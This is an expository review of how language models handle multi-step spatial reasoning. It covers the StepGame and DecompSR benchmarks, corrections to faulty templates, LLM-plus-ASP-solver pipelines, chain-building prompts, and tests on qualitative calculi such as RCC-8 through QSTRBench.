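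Rules written this way also work in situations that training didn't cover. In gSCAN, a simulated agent follows commands such as "push a big square" on a grid, and some test sets contain kinds of cases deliberately left out of training. On one of these sets, three trained systems scored essentially zero and the pipeline scored 100%. In another experiment, a robot had to rearrange coloured blocks in three to ten moves. GPT-3 alone produced no correct plan in 40 attempts. When it only had to translate the starting and final positions, it made no mistakes, and the solver found a correct plan every time.

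This shows that the method works on more than one benchmark, but it still depends on knowledge supplied by people. Almost every task needed some rules of its own, and gSCAN needed several pages of them. Yang and colleagues list the handwritten modules as a limitation, since general commonsense knowledge would be much harder to write down than the geometry of a grid.

The comparison shows that misreading single sentences explains little of GPT-3's failure on StepGame. GPT-3 could turn almost any sentence into the correct relation, yet it failed most questions that required combining several relations. It had trouble finding the right links, composing them, and knowing the convention for composing them. The comparison can't separate these three causes, because the solver took over all three tasks at once.

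This result is also weak evidence that a language model and a solver together can handle spatial language in general. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with a lookup table of StepGame's sentence templates and got every corrected question right without a language model. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), a thesis that includes the StepGame research, warns that high accuracy on the benchmark doesn't imply robustness to real prose. StepGame also uses single letters in place of everyday objects, so knowing that a lamp normally stands on a table, for example, neither helps nor misleads a reader.

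Translation gets harder as the writing becomes more natural. Yang and colleagues also tested the pipeline on CLUTRR, a set of short stories about family relationships with sentences written by crowdworkers. GPT-3's translation mistakes caused 21 wrong answers in 400 questions, compared with one in 1,000 on StepGame. In one story, two people asked their mother if they could play in the pool, and GPT-3 recorded one of them as the other's mother, an error the solver could not detect.

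However, a person no longer has to write the rules. Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026), in *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, gave models an empty file, 100 example questions with answers, access to clingo, and an hour to write a complete ASP program. The questions were about images and videos, whose contents the models received as ready-made facts. On GQA, a set of questions about real photographs, programs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged between 92.8% and 98.8% on new questions, while a handwritten program scored 77.5%. GPT-5's programs averaged 41.8%, mostly because they often produced no answer.

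The same experiment gives little support for reusing rules across very different tasks. Access to a handwritten program from another dataset changed the three successful models' scores by at most 3.4 points, and Higuera Ruiz and colleagues note that such programs don't transfer when the facts come in a different format. Their models could instead work out each dataset's conventions by checking their rules against the example answers, which a model given only one StepGame story and a question can't do.

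## StepGame with its errors corrected

Yang and colleagues checked a sample of StepGame's official answers by hand and found that more than a tenth of the sample was wrong, but they didn't trace the errors to their source. Li and colleagues, at the University of Leeds, traced the errors and corrected the benchmark. They used the corrected version to find out which part of a multi-step question GPT models got wrong, and wrote two prompts to help with that part.

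### Fourteen faulty templates

Shi and colleagues' generator computes each official answer from the selected relations, not from the sentences generated to express them. If one of its 214 templates expresses the wrong relation, the story describes a different layout from the one used to compute the official answer, and a reader who understands every sentence can be marked wrong.

Li and colleagues found 14 faulty templates. Nine swap the two objects, saying that A is to the right of B when B should be to the right of A. Three give a wrong direction, such as 10 o'clock for the lower left. The other two leave out one of the letters and produce sentences like "C is diagonally left and above C". Li and colleagues could correct most of these, but they had to discard the sentences with a missing letter and two wordings that the generator used for several different directions, because the text didn't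 show which letter or direction the answer was based on.

They put the errors down to poor quality control over the crowdworkers who wrote the templates. Shi and colleagues write that they collected wordings for one relation and then adapted them by hand to the others, which could also have introduced errors. One faulty sentence describes something "to the right and above", which is correct for the upper right, but the generator also used it for the lower right and the upper left. That looks more like a mistake in adapting the wording than a crowdworker's mistake.

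One bad sentence is enough to affect a story, so longer stories are more often affected. In the clean version, the share of affected stories rises from 7.64% at k = 1 to 54.29% at k = 10. That is very close to the 55% expected by chance if each of ten sentences has a 7.64% risk of being faulty (1 − 0.9236¹⁰). Stories with distractors have more sentences, and the share affected rises from 20.43% to 74.21%.

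The loss in scores grew much more slowly. A faulty sentence doesn't affect the answer if it lies off the path between the two letters in the question, and that path is usually shorter than k. Even a reversed step on the path may leave the final direction unchanged. Yang and colleagues' pipeline, tested on stories with distractors, lost about 7% of the marks at k = 1 and 12% at k = 10, nearly all of them because of wrong labels.

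Bad labels therefore lower the scores of accurate systems the most, and hardly affect a model that usually gets the answer wrong anyway. Li later tested Llama-3-8B on 1,000 original and 1,000 corrected questions at each k. The correction raised its score from 62.6% to 66.2% at k = 1, but only from 5.0% to 5.1% at k = 10. So the bad templates explain why the pipeline's score fell a tenth short of perfect, but not why language models did so much worse on long chains.

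The public templates now include corrections, according to Li. Scores from before and after early 2024 are comparable only if it is clear which version each study used.

### Reading one relation, combining several

To separate reading from reasoning, Li and colleagues gave models 200 StepGame sentences and asked for each one as a formal relation. The larger models made almost no mistakes, yet the same models did badly when asked StepGame questions in a plain few-shot prompt:

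| Model | Single sentences translated correctly | Questions right, k = 1 | Questions right, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3) | 99% | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96% | 62% | 20% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 63% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 77% | 37% | 7% |

The Llama figures come from Li's thesis. These models had already lost a surprising amount of accuracy at k = 1, where the story is a single sentence. One likely reason is that a translation counts as correct in either direction, while an answer must give the relation in the direction asked, so the model often has to reverse it. The prompts for the two tests also differed, so reversal may not explain the whole gap.

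With an ASP solver handling inference, text-davinci-003 got 998 of 1,000 corrected questions right. Both errors came from the clock-face wording that the original pipeline had also mistranslated. On questions requiring ten reasoning steps (k = 10), the model scored 100% with the solver and 22% without it. This comparison is cleaner than the one Yang and colleagues could make, because the labels are sound and the same model was tested with and without the solver.

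*QSTRBench* points out that mistranslations should still be more likely in longer stories, but this translator is so accurate that the effect is too small to show up in 100 questions at each k.

Li and colleagues' lookup program, which replaces the language model, got all 1,000 questions right. Looking up each sentence's template amounts to running StepGame's generator backwards, so the perfect score is best read as a check that the corrected sentences and answers agree. The program can't parse a sentence that fits no template until someone adds one for it.

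### Link, map, calculate

Neither of these methods improved the language model's reasoning, so Li and colleagues next tried to improve it with prompts. Yang and colleagues' chain-of-thought examples had listed the relations along the path and then stated the answer without showing how the relations add up. One example follows the path W–M–Q–O–E, gives each letter's position relative to the next (lower right, lower right, right, upper right), and then states the answer, "lower-right".

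Li and colleagues' version of the same example starts with W at (0,0) and breaks each step into three parts. *Link* finds an unused sentence that mentions the current letter. *Map* restates it as a simple relation that gives the next letter's position, reversing the original if necessary. *Calculate* adds the offset for that direction.

| Link | Map | Calculate |
|---|---|---|
| W and M | M is to the upper left of W | M = (0,0) + (−1,1) = (−1,1) |
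| M and Q | Q is to the upper left of M | Q = (−1,1) + (−1,1) = (−2,2) |
| Q and O | O is to the left of Q | O = (−2,2) + (−1,0) = (−3,2) |
| O and E | E is to the lower left of O | E = (−3,2) + (−1,−1) = (−4,1) |

E ends up above and to the left of W, so W is to the lower right of E. The model receives several worked solutions like this one before a new story.

The models' written steps also show where they went wrong, which was most often in handling the links. In one ten-relation story, the route from B to Q began with the link from B to V, but B was also linked to W. The model went to W and then to P, where the chain ended. It returned to B but overlooked the link to V, wrote that B had no other direct relation, and concluded that the story didn't contain the answer.

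### Building the chain first

In Li and colleagues' other prompting method, the model finds the whole chain before calculating anything. The method adapts *tree-of-thoughts*, a 2023 technique in which a model proposes several next steps, rates them, and continues with the best.

In one of their examples, the task is to get from G to Q. The model first reduces the story to a list of linked letters, without directions: C–R, L–Q, C–J, J–E, T–A, G–N, G–A, L–Y, R–Q and Y–T. The search then goes as follows:

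1. The model lists every way to extend the chain with an unused link. From G, it can go to N or to A.
2. It grades each new chain as "sure", "likely" or "impossible". N appears in no other link, so G–N is impossible. A also appears in T–A, so G–A is likely.
3. The search procedure turns the grades into numbers, keeps up to three of the best chains, and returns to the first step until a chain reaches Q. Here the result is G–A–T–Y–L–Q.
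4. The finished chain goes into the chain-of-thought prompt, and the model only has to map and calculate.

In a story without distractors, the links form a single line, so the only choice in the search is which way to go from the first letter. Distractors would add side branches and make the search harder.

In the original experiments, GPT-4 built the chain for every model, even when a weaker one did the rest. The table gives the scores at k = 10, including two models that Li tested later for the thesis:

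| Model | Plain | Chain-of-thought | Chain built first | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 24% | 35% | 100 (last score: 20) |
| text-davinci-003 | 22% | 32% | 50% | 100 (last score: 20) |
| GPT-4 | 25% | 65% | 95% | 20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (thesis) | 29% | 72% | 89% | 100 |
| GPT-4o (thesis) | 29% | 81% | 84% | 100 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4 got every question right at k = 1 but only a quarter at k = 10. In *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, Li and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in StepGame is building the chain from shuffled sentences, and that GPT-4 handles the spatial part well once it has the chain. GPT-4's scores fit this conclusion, but text-davinci-003 still got half of the questions wrong when given chains built by GPT-4, so finding the links was only part of the problem for the weaker models.

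### How far to trust the 95%

The 95% score is 19 correct answers out of 20, with an exact binomial 95% confidence interval of 75% to 99.9%. Chain-of-thought alone got 13 out of 20, with an interval of 41% to 85%, so the two intervals overlap. Scores at other lengths vary irregularly, as expected from such small samples. With the chain built first, GPT-4 scored 85% at k = 3 and 100% at k = 9, although longer chains should be harder.

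Li and colleagues had shown this problem themselves. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 30, 100 and 1,000 questions at each k, and only the largest set gave a steady decline. They used 20 questions for GPT-4 to limit the cost.

Pooling the 160 questions from k = 3 to k = 10 gives steadier results. GPT-4 got 37.5% of them right with the plain prompt, 79% with chain-of-thought and 90% with the chain built first. Both gains over the plain prompt are far too large to be chance. Building the chain first adds less over chain-of-thought, and how much it adds seems to depend on the model. In Li's later tests on 100 questions, it added 17 points for GPT-4 Turbo at k = 10 but only three for GPT-4o, and a three-point gain is well within the margin of error.

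The plain prompt is also a weak baseline. It lists the possible answers and explains clock and compass directions but doesn't mention the grid, whereas the chain-of-thought prompt supplies both the grid's rules and a method for using them. The results show that GPT-4 could carry out a procedure written by people, usually without a mistake, but not that it could come up with the procedure itself.

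The prompt may also have caused some of the remaining errors. Among the cases that both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o got wrong, Li found that a common mistake came in the last step. In one case, M was at (0,0) and X at (−1,−1), and both models answered that M was to the lower right of X instead of the upper right. The question is where M is relative to X, but under the prompt the model puts M at the origin and calculates where X is, so it then has to reverse the result. Yang and colleagues' solver program puts the other letter at the origin, so its final coordinates give the answer directly. Li and colleagues could have set up their prompt the same way.

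GPT-4o also didn't always use the chain it received. In one case it built its own from the story instead. That can give the right answer when the supplied chain is wrong, but here it looked for a route from T to G when the question was about W and G.

Newer models have long since replaced all of these. Microsoft had already retired text-davinci-003 from its cloud service when Li and colleagues published their paper in March 2024, so that part of the experiment can't be repeated there. Rajpal and colleagues have since tried the combination of tree-of-thoughts and chain-of-thought on newer models, testing the open ones on 500 questions at each k. At k = 10, it raised Llama 3.1 70B from 27% to 72%, but it raised Qwen3-32B, run in reasoning mode, only from 50% to 54%. GPT-5.1 reached 70% with its reasoning turned off. A model that already writes out its own steps may gain less from being told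 which steps to write, but two open models are too few to establish this.

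## Chains of up to a hundred steps

StepGame stops at ten relations, and its ten-relation questions take only about four steps on average, so it can't test very long chains. *DecompSR*, which McPheat and colleagues released in November 2025 and revised in 2026, has questions that need exactly 1 to 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps. Language models working alone did badly on it well before 100 steps. More surprisingly, the solver pipeline also did badly on the longest stories.

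### Making k the true number of steps

The generator takes a random walk of k steps on a grid, never landing on the same square twice, and puts an object on each square it visits. The walk from A through B and C to D is allowed, for example, but its next step couldn't go to the lower right of D, because C is already there. The generator then writes one sentence per step, using about 20 templates for each direction, and a question about the objects at the two ends of the walk.

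Unlike in StepGame, every sentence in a DecompSR story without distractors is necessary, because leaving one out disconnects the two ends of the chain. The ban on revisiting squares also removes loops, which a reader could skip without changing the answer. No two objects overlap, so there are eight possible answers instead of StepGame's nine.

To check the official answers, McPheat and colleagues gave the generator's facts to clingo, which got every question right. The English could still be unclear. One story says only that XGD is "in the front right corner" of XA. The official answer is upper right, but GPT-4o and OpenAI's o4-mini both chose lower right, which would be correct on a plan of a theatre with the front at the bottom. Most models missed the same one-step questions, as one would expect if a few templates are ambiguous.

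### Four properties

The benchmark has more than five million questions, and researchers can change its settings one at a time. Each setting tests a different aspect of *compositionality*, the ability to work out the meaning of a whole from its parts and how they combine.

| Property | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | The chain gets longer | The prompt shows solved stories of up to ten steps, and the test story has 50 |
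| Systematicity | Invented words replace the directions | "XU is to the absol voure of XJX" means lower right |
| Substitutivity | The objects get other names, or the story is in another language | First names, British cities or nonsense words replace labels such as XU |
| Overgeneralisation | The test story is messier than the solved examples | The examples are in order, and the test story is shuffled or has distractors |

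### Scores and the guess rate

The *guess rate* is the score expected from someone who ignores the story. Picking one of eight answers at random gives 12.5%. Always answering "upper left" could do somewhat better, because a long random walk rarely ends exactly level with its start or exactly above or below it. Unless the generator balances the answers, this strategy should score roughly 18% at ten steps and 23% at a hundred, so a score of 20% on a long chain is not evidence of reasoning.

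For the main test, the prompt contained five solved examples and the stories were shuffled:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 60% | 29% | 21% | 15% | 18% | 15% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98% | 77% | 37% | 20% | 12% | 10% | 9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99% | 67% | 62% | 34% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| o3-mini | 98% | 76% | 51% | 43% | 17% | 15% | 8% |
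| o4-mini | 99% | 83% | 65% | 52% | 36% | 17% | 7% |

At ten steps, most of the models tested scored near the guess rate, but the last three in the table were clearly above it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept their scores up longest, but they too had dropped by the 50-step mark and were approaching the guess rate at 100. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the table is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

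OpenAI's o1 did worse than guessing, scoring 4% at ten steps and close to 0% from 20 steps on. It often replied that the story didn't contain enough information, which counts as wrong. This happened much more often when the prompt included the five solved examples. At five steps, o1 scored 21% with the examples and 47% without them.

### The unstated grid again

o1's reply is usually correct if taken literally. The prompt lists the eight answers and explains clock and compass directions, but it doesn't include the rule that every move is one square long. The solved examples give only final answers, so a model has to infer this rule from them.

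The missing rule matters even with two steps. If the eight directions are equally likely and the second move can't undo the first, there are 56 possible pairs. In 24 of them, the moves go in opposite directions on at least one axis. For example, going to the upper left and then right leads directly above the start only if both moves cover the same horizontal distance. A model that got only the other 32 pairs right would score 57%, close to GPT-4o's 60%.

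That could be a coincidence, but the published mistakes support the same conclusion. McPheat and colleagues print one randomly chosen wrong answer at each k from 1 to 5 for each of DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o4-mini. Twelve of these come from stories with more than one step, and nine of the twelve are possible if distances can vary. In one, XFM is below XAJ, and XJR is to the upper left of XFM. The official answer puts XJR directly left of XAJ, while o4-mini chose lower left, which is correct if XFM is far enough below XAJ. McPheat and colleagues interpret such answers as partly correct because the model gets the rough direction but not the full relation, but an unstated convention would produce the same pattern.

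The grid convention can't explain all the errors. Some of GPT-4o's answers are wrong on any reading, and o4-mini scored 80% on ten-step stories when the sentences were in order. Almost no ten-step question has a definite answer without the grid, so o4-mini must usually have assumed it.

### Invented words and new names

With invented direction words, GPT-4o's score fell from 99% to 37% on one-step questions and to about the guess rate on two-step questions. The prompt shows five solved stories in both the invented language and English, and the model has to work out the vocabulary by comparing them. McPheat and colleagues conclude that language models lack systematicity in this domain.

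That conclusion is too strong for this test. A one-step question requires no composition, so GPT-4o failed there mainly because it hadn't learned the words. The prompt also teaches some of them wrongly, because three of its 25 sentence pairs don't match. "Voure" usually means "right" but once stands for the 6 o'clock position, "picited" means both "above" and "north east", and a phrase that should mean "lower left" is translated as "over". A model that compared the sentences carefully would find contradictions. The reasoning model o4-mini still got 51% at one step and 26% at ten, half its plain-English score at each length.

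Changing the objects' names between people, cities and nonsense words made little difference. Translating the stories into Hindi also had little effect compared with lengthening the chains. Swedish was harder, with GPT-4o getting 82% of one-step questions right and o4-mini only 30%. McPheat and colleagues don't explain why o4-mini did so much worse.

### Shuffled sentences

The order of the sentences mattered far more to o4-mini than names did. In this experiment, the solved examples were all in order and free of distractors:

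| Stories given to o4-mini | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 89% | 80% | 77% | 69% | 39% |
| In order, with distractors | 87% | 73% | 61% | 39% | 20% |
| Shuffled | 86% | 65% | 48% | 16% | 7% |

At 50 steps, shuffling the sentences lowered o4-mini's score by 53 percentage points. Both versions of the story require the same additions, so most of the difficulty was in finding the next link. That agrees with what Li and colleagues found when they gave GPT-4 the chain in advance, and with the theory that following links is the serial part of the task. At ten steps, GPT-4o scored only 24% with ordered sentences, compared with 20% with shuffled ones. Its replies were about six tokens long, too short to include intermediate steps.

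Shuffled stories seem to be harder for the models than ordered ones, whatever examples the prompt contains. On shuffled ten-step stories, o4-mini did better after ordered examples (65%) than after shuffled ones (52%), and o1 had trouble with shuffled stories even when the prompt contained no examples. These scores don't support what the name "overgeneralisation" suggests, that the ordered examples misled the models into relying on order.

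The amount a model writes may also limit its score. On the English stories, o4-mini wrote an average of 2,277 tokens at ten steps, 3,250 at 20 and 3,068 at 100, so its output fell from about 230 tokens per step at ten steps to 31 at 100. McPheat and colleagues left the models on their default settings and don't report trying higher reasoning effort. They also capped Claude 3.7 Sonnet's replies at 512 tokens. The models might therefore have scored higher at 50 and 100 steps if they had written out more working.

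### Translation also gets worse

In the solver experiment, the model had only to turn the story into facts, and clingo did the rest with essentially the same rules that Yang and colleagues had used. The version McPheat and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 compares seven translators. The table shows five of them, with all scores except GPT-4o's rounded to the nearest ten per cent:

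| Translator | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 90% | 81% | 56% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 20% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Perfect translation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The solver still helped a great deal. At 20 steps, GPT-4o scored 81% with it and 15% without. But at 100 steps, the best pipelines got half of the questions wrong, so the usual account, in which models decline with k and solver pipelines stay near 100%, holds only for short stories. The last row shows that the solver never failed when the facts were right, so the errors came from the facts it was given.

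Translations went wrong in several ways, and each has a different effect on the solver:

- A syntax error, such as a malformed fact, stops the program from running. Larger models made considerably fewer of these.
- A missing fact breaks the chain, and the solver returns no answer. In a story without distractors, any missing fact on the chain is fatal.
- An invented fact can put an object in two places at once, which gives several answers. Invented or incorrect facts were the main cause of multiple answers.
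- A fact with the wrong direction or with its objects swapped usually gives one answer, with no sign that anything is wrong.
- An extra query also gives several answers, but this was rare. The worst model did it in 0.2% of cases.

### How small errors add up

If a system gets each step right with probability p and its mistakes are independent, it gets a chain of k steps right with probability pᵏ. When p is close to 1, that probability falls to one half after about 0.69/(1 − p) steps.

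Gemini 2.5 Flash fits this formula well. With p = 0.993, meaning seven mistakes in every thousand steps, it gives:

| | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.993ᵏ | 93% | 87% | 70% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with solver | 90% | 90% | 70% | 50% |

A constant error rate of 0.7% per step is therefore enough to produce the fall to 50%, even if Gemini gets no worse at translating as the story grows. Increasing p from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the success rate at 100 steps from 37% to 90%, so a small improvement at each step could be mistaken for the sudden emergence of an ability.

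No single value of p fits GPT-4o's scores. Its 88% at one step would predict 28% at 10 steps, but it scored 90%. Accumulated errors don't explain its failures on the one-sentence stories. Its scores at 10 and 20 steps both imply p = 0.9895, which predicts 35% at 100 steps, but it scored 24%. It apparently made more mistakes per sentence in the longest stories. Kimi K2 failed most of the time even on one sentence, so length wasn't its main problem.

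Even for Gemini, p only approximates the accuracy per sentence. The scores combine stories with and without distractors, and those with distractors have more than k sentences. Some mistakes also don't change the answer. If the true position is twelve squares to the left and nine up, misreading one "left" as "upper left" changes the nine to a ten, and the answer is still "upper left". *QSTRBench* warns that a single mistranslation will make the solver fail, which is true of a missing link but not of every wrong direction.

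The formula fits less well for models working alone. On shuffled stories, o4-mini lost 16 points between one step and two, but only 13 between five and ten. It lost far more points at the first combination of two relations, where the unstated grid first matters, than at any later one.

### The whole story at once

McPheat and colleagues gave each translator the entire story in one prompt, along with one translated 12-sentence example, and told it to write only the facts and the query. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, had translated each sentence separately. A model that sees one sentence at a time can't skip one of a hundred sentences or confuse one with the next.

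Separate translation could make errors much rarer, though they would still accumulate. When Li and colleagues reran the 2023 pipeline on 1,000 corrected StepGame questions, translation errors made two answers wrong. The questions averaged about 2.5 steps, which gives two harmful errors in roughly 2,500 steps, or p = 0.9992. At that rate, about 92% of 100-step questions would be answered correctly. This estimate extrapolates from short stories and assumes that the sentences in the two benchmarks are equally hard to translate, but it suggests that a good part of the decline comes from translating everything in one pass.

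A pipeline could also check its own output and send faulty translations back to the model. A translation is faulty if the solver finds no answer or several answers, or if a story of 100 sentences yields only 99 facts. *ASP-Bench* (Szeider, 2026) tested this kind of feedback on 128 problems that require a model to write a complete answer set program from an English description. An agent that could run the solver, read the result and revise its program solved all of them. Those problems test modelling more than accuracy over a long text, so the result may not carry over to stories of a hundred sentences. Feedback also wouldn't catch a single reversed direction in a story without distractors.

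## Formal calculi of regions, directions and intervals

DecompSR's stories have a single correct answer only because every step is assumed to have the same length, which the stories never state. Formal calculi don't make this assumption, so when the facts allow several arrangements, the correct answer is the full list of relations that could hold. Models can't lose marks for missing an unstated assumption, but the task is harder in another way, because finding one arrangement that fits the facts is not enough.

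### What a calculus contains

*A Survey of Qualitative Spatial and Temporal Calculi* (Dylla, Lee and colleagues, 2016) describes a *qualitative calculus* as a finite set of relations with rules for reversing and combining them. Exactly one *base relation* holds between any two things. The nine base relations of the cardinal direction calculus are the eight compass directions and "in the same place". "North" means due north at any distance, and "north-east" covers everything between due north and due east.

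Reversing a relation gives its *converse*, so the converse of south-west is north-east. A *composition table* lists, for every pair of relations, all the relations that could result from combining them. For many calculi, researchers have also worked out each relation's *conceptual neighbours*, the relations that can directly follow it as things move or change shape. A balloon due north of a tower can drift straight into the north-east, but it must pass through some other relation to reach the east.

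Two entries show how the composition table works. If A is north of B and B is east of C, then A is north-east of C, whatever the distances. If A is north of B and B is south-west of C, then A could be north-west, west or south-west of C. A must be to the west because it is on the same north–south line as B, but how far north or south it is relative to C depends on two unknown distances. On StepGame's grid, the only answer would be "left".

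The whole table can be derived by treating the two axes separately. Steps in opposite directions along an axis leave the result on that axis undetermined, and every other combination determines it. The table therefore gives one possible relation in 49 of its 81 entries, three in 28, and all nine in the remaining four.

### Eight relations between regions

RCC-8, a version of the *region connection calculus*, is probably the best-known spatial calculus. It ignores direction and covers only contact, overlap and containment:

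| Symbol | Relation of x to y | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DC | They don't touch | Iceland and Ireland |
| EC | They touch but share no area | France and Spain |
| PO | They share some area, and neither contains the other | Turkey and Europe |
| TPP | x is part of y and reaches its edge | California and the United States |
| NTPP | x is part of y and doesn't reach its edge | Kansas and the United States |
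| TPPi | Converse of TPP | The United States and California |
| NTPPi | Converse of NTPP | The United States and Kansas |
| EQ | They cover the same area | Washington, D.C. and the District of Columbia |

Some compositions are obvious. Kansas is inside the United States, which doesn't touch Iceland, so Kansas doesn't touch Iceland. Others give no information. If x doesn't touch y and y doesn't touch z, all eight relations between x and z remain possible.

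The same methods apply to time. Allen's interval algebra has 13 relations between periods, such as "before", "meets" (one ends exactly when the other starts) and "during".

### Working through a network

A symbolic reasoner needs more than single table entries, because a description usually links many things. It stores the set of relations still possible for each pair, starting with all of them if the description says nothing about that pair. It then takes three things at a time and applies this rule:

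r(x,y) ← r(x,y) ∩ (r(x,z) ∘ r(z,y))

Here r(x,y) is the set of relations still possible between x and y, ∘ means looking up the composition, and ∩ keeps only the relations in both sets. The reasoner repeats this update for every x, y and z until nothing changes, a procedure called *algebraic closure*.

Suppose A is north of B, B is south-west of C, A is north-east of D, and D is west of C. Two routes lead from A to C:

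| Route | Relations combined | Possible relations of A to C |
|---|---|---|
| Through B | North, then south-west | North-west, west, south-west |
| Through D | North-east, then west | North-west, north, north-east |
| Both | | North-west |

North-west is the only direction in both lists, so the two routes together give the answer, though neither does alone. In a StepGame story, by contrast, following one chain to its end is always enough.

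The procedure always stops, because each step can only remove relations and there are finitely many. It is also fast, since composing two relations takes only table look-ups (*Algebraic Properties of Qualitative Spatio-Temporal Calculi*, 2013). If no relation is left for some pair, the description is inconsistent.

In some calculi, the procedure can miss a contradiction. Dylla and colleagues give the example of four points in strictly increasing order on a line that has only three positions. This is impossible, but the procedure doesn't detect it because it checks only three points at a time. For several calculi, mathematicians have proved that the procedure detects every contradiction.

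### From ChatGPT-4 to GPT-5.2

Anthony Cohn, one of the inventors of RCC-8, was the first to test a language model on it. In *An Evaluation of ChatGPT-4's Qualitative Spatial Reasoning Capabilities in RCC-8* (2023), he asked the model for 49 entries of the composition table, leaving out the trivial ones with "equal". ChatGPT-4 got 11 completely right. Given two regions, neither of which touches a third, it said that they could only be apart or touching, because an overlap would connect them through the third region. This is wrong, because two regions can overlap without either of them touching the third.

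In *Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?*, Cohn and Blackwell (2024) put the same 49 questions to six models, 30 times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 35% of its answers completely right. The researchers also gave partial credit, dividing the number of relations in both the model's answer and the correct one by the number in either. Claude's average on this measure was 0.69, and it fell to 0.58 when invented words such as "fablon" replaced the names of the relations. All six models did worse with invented names, which suggests that they relied partly on text about RCC-8 in their training data.

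The same two researchers published *QSTRBench* in May 2026. It has 1,806 questions on nine calculi of space and time: 1,602 on composition, 102 on converses and 102 on conceptual neighbours. They tested 32 models, one at two levels of reasoning effort. An answer counts as correct only if it lists exactly the right relations, so a random guess at an RCC-8 composition has one chance in 255 of being right.

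GPT-5.2 at high effort did best overall, with 92%. It took the whole benchmark three times:

| Calculus | Base relations | Correct in each run | Neighbour errors, all runs | Other errors, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal directions | 9 | 99, 99 and 99 of 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Allen's intervals | 13 | 193, 193 and 192 of 195 | 6 | 1 |
| RCC-8 | 8 | 76 of 80 on average | 11 | 1 |
| Intervals with durations (INDU) | 25 | 660, 661 and 664 of 675 | 31 | 9 |
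| RCC-22 | 22 | 407, 415 and 408 of 528 | 55 | 299 |

Outside RCC-22, questions about neighbours caused most of the errors, although they make up only a small part of the test. In all three runs, GPT-5.2 left out "equal" as a neighbour of "partially overlapping". The two relations are neighbours because a coin sliding over another of the same size partially overlaps it until the two coincide. The point is subtle, since another calculus in the benchmark has nearly the same eight relations but defines closeness differently and does not treat these two as neighbours.

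RCC-22 accounts for more than four fifths of GPT-5.2's errors on the whole benchmark. It adds relations for regions with hollows, such as a spoon that is partly inside a cup without being part of the cup. Most of these errors were in composition. Cohn and Blackwell point out that RCC-22 is much less documented than INDU, which has more relations but caused far fewer errors. Training data could explain this difference, but the geometry of RCC-22 is also harder. INDU requires only ordering endpoints and comparing lengths, while RCC-22 requires working out how two concave shapes can fit around a third.

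The scores also depend on how much a model writes. GPT-5 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 89% on its default setting, but GPT-5.1, released between them, scored 22%. It wrote an average of 24 tokens per question, compared with 4,149 for GPT-5 and 1,845 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 was designed to adjust how much it reasons to the difficulty of the question, and it apparently did almost no reasoning on these questions.

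### Memory or inference

The RCC-8 table has been in print for decades, so a model could score well by recalling it. To test this, Cohn and Blackwell asked OpenAI's o1 the 80 RCC-8 questions with many different descriptions of the relations.

One prompt named RCC-8 but left out all the definitions. o1 still got 81% right, so it had learned something about RCC-8 in training. The score doesn't show whether it remembered the table itself or remembered the definitions and worked out the entries.

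Another prompt gave the right definitions under the wrong names and didn't mention RCC-8. "PO", for example, meant that two regions don't touch, and "DC" meant that they partially overlap. A model that recited the usual table would get only two of the 64 composition questions right. o1 scored 80% on the full set, so it can't have been looking up answers by name. It could still have recognised each definition, recalled the entry under the usual name and translated the result back. *QSTRBench* doesn't rule that out either.

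The hardest version used invented names and replaced the verbal definitions with drawings made of letters. "Therine" was XXBBYY, where X and Y mark space belonging to one region and B marks space belonging to both. o1 scored 53%, far too high for guessing, so familiar names and wording can't explain all of its success. The drop has at least two possible causes: without standard names or verbal definitions, o1 had little to connect the questions with anything it had read, and it may also have had trouble reading the drawings. Invented names made little difference when the definitions were in words. Drawings made little difference when the names were standard, but o1 could have ignored the drawings and relied on the names.

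The drawings are also flawed because they show regions as segments of a line. Three segments of a line can't all touch one another without overlapping, as France, Belgium and Germany do. The official answers include such cases, so a model that took the drawings literally would lose marks for correct reasoning. The 53% is therefore weak evidence that o1 depended on memory.

### Several routes at once

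Memory matters much less if the prompt contains the table. Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025), in *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, gave models the full composition table and a network of relations, then asked for the relation between two of its members. They varied the length of the routes between the two and the number of routes. Each problem had exactly one answer, but finding it could require combining several routes, as in the example with A and C. These are the scores of o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, with routes of nine steps:

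| Routes | RCC-8 | Allen's intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 78% |
| 2 | 48% | 44% |
| 3 | 30% | 30% |

Each score comes from about 50 questions, so the margin of error is up to 14 points, but the decline is much larger. o3-mini combined chains of nine relations fairly well, but did worse when it had to work out which relations each of several routes allowed and keep only those common to all.

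The written reasoning of two smaller open models suggests a possible cause. The models tried to list and check every route, but the share they found fell rapidly as the number of routes grew. A symbolic reasoner works on three things at a time, so it never has to list whole routes.

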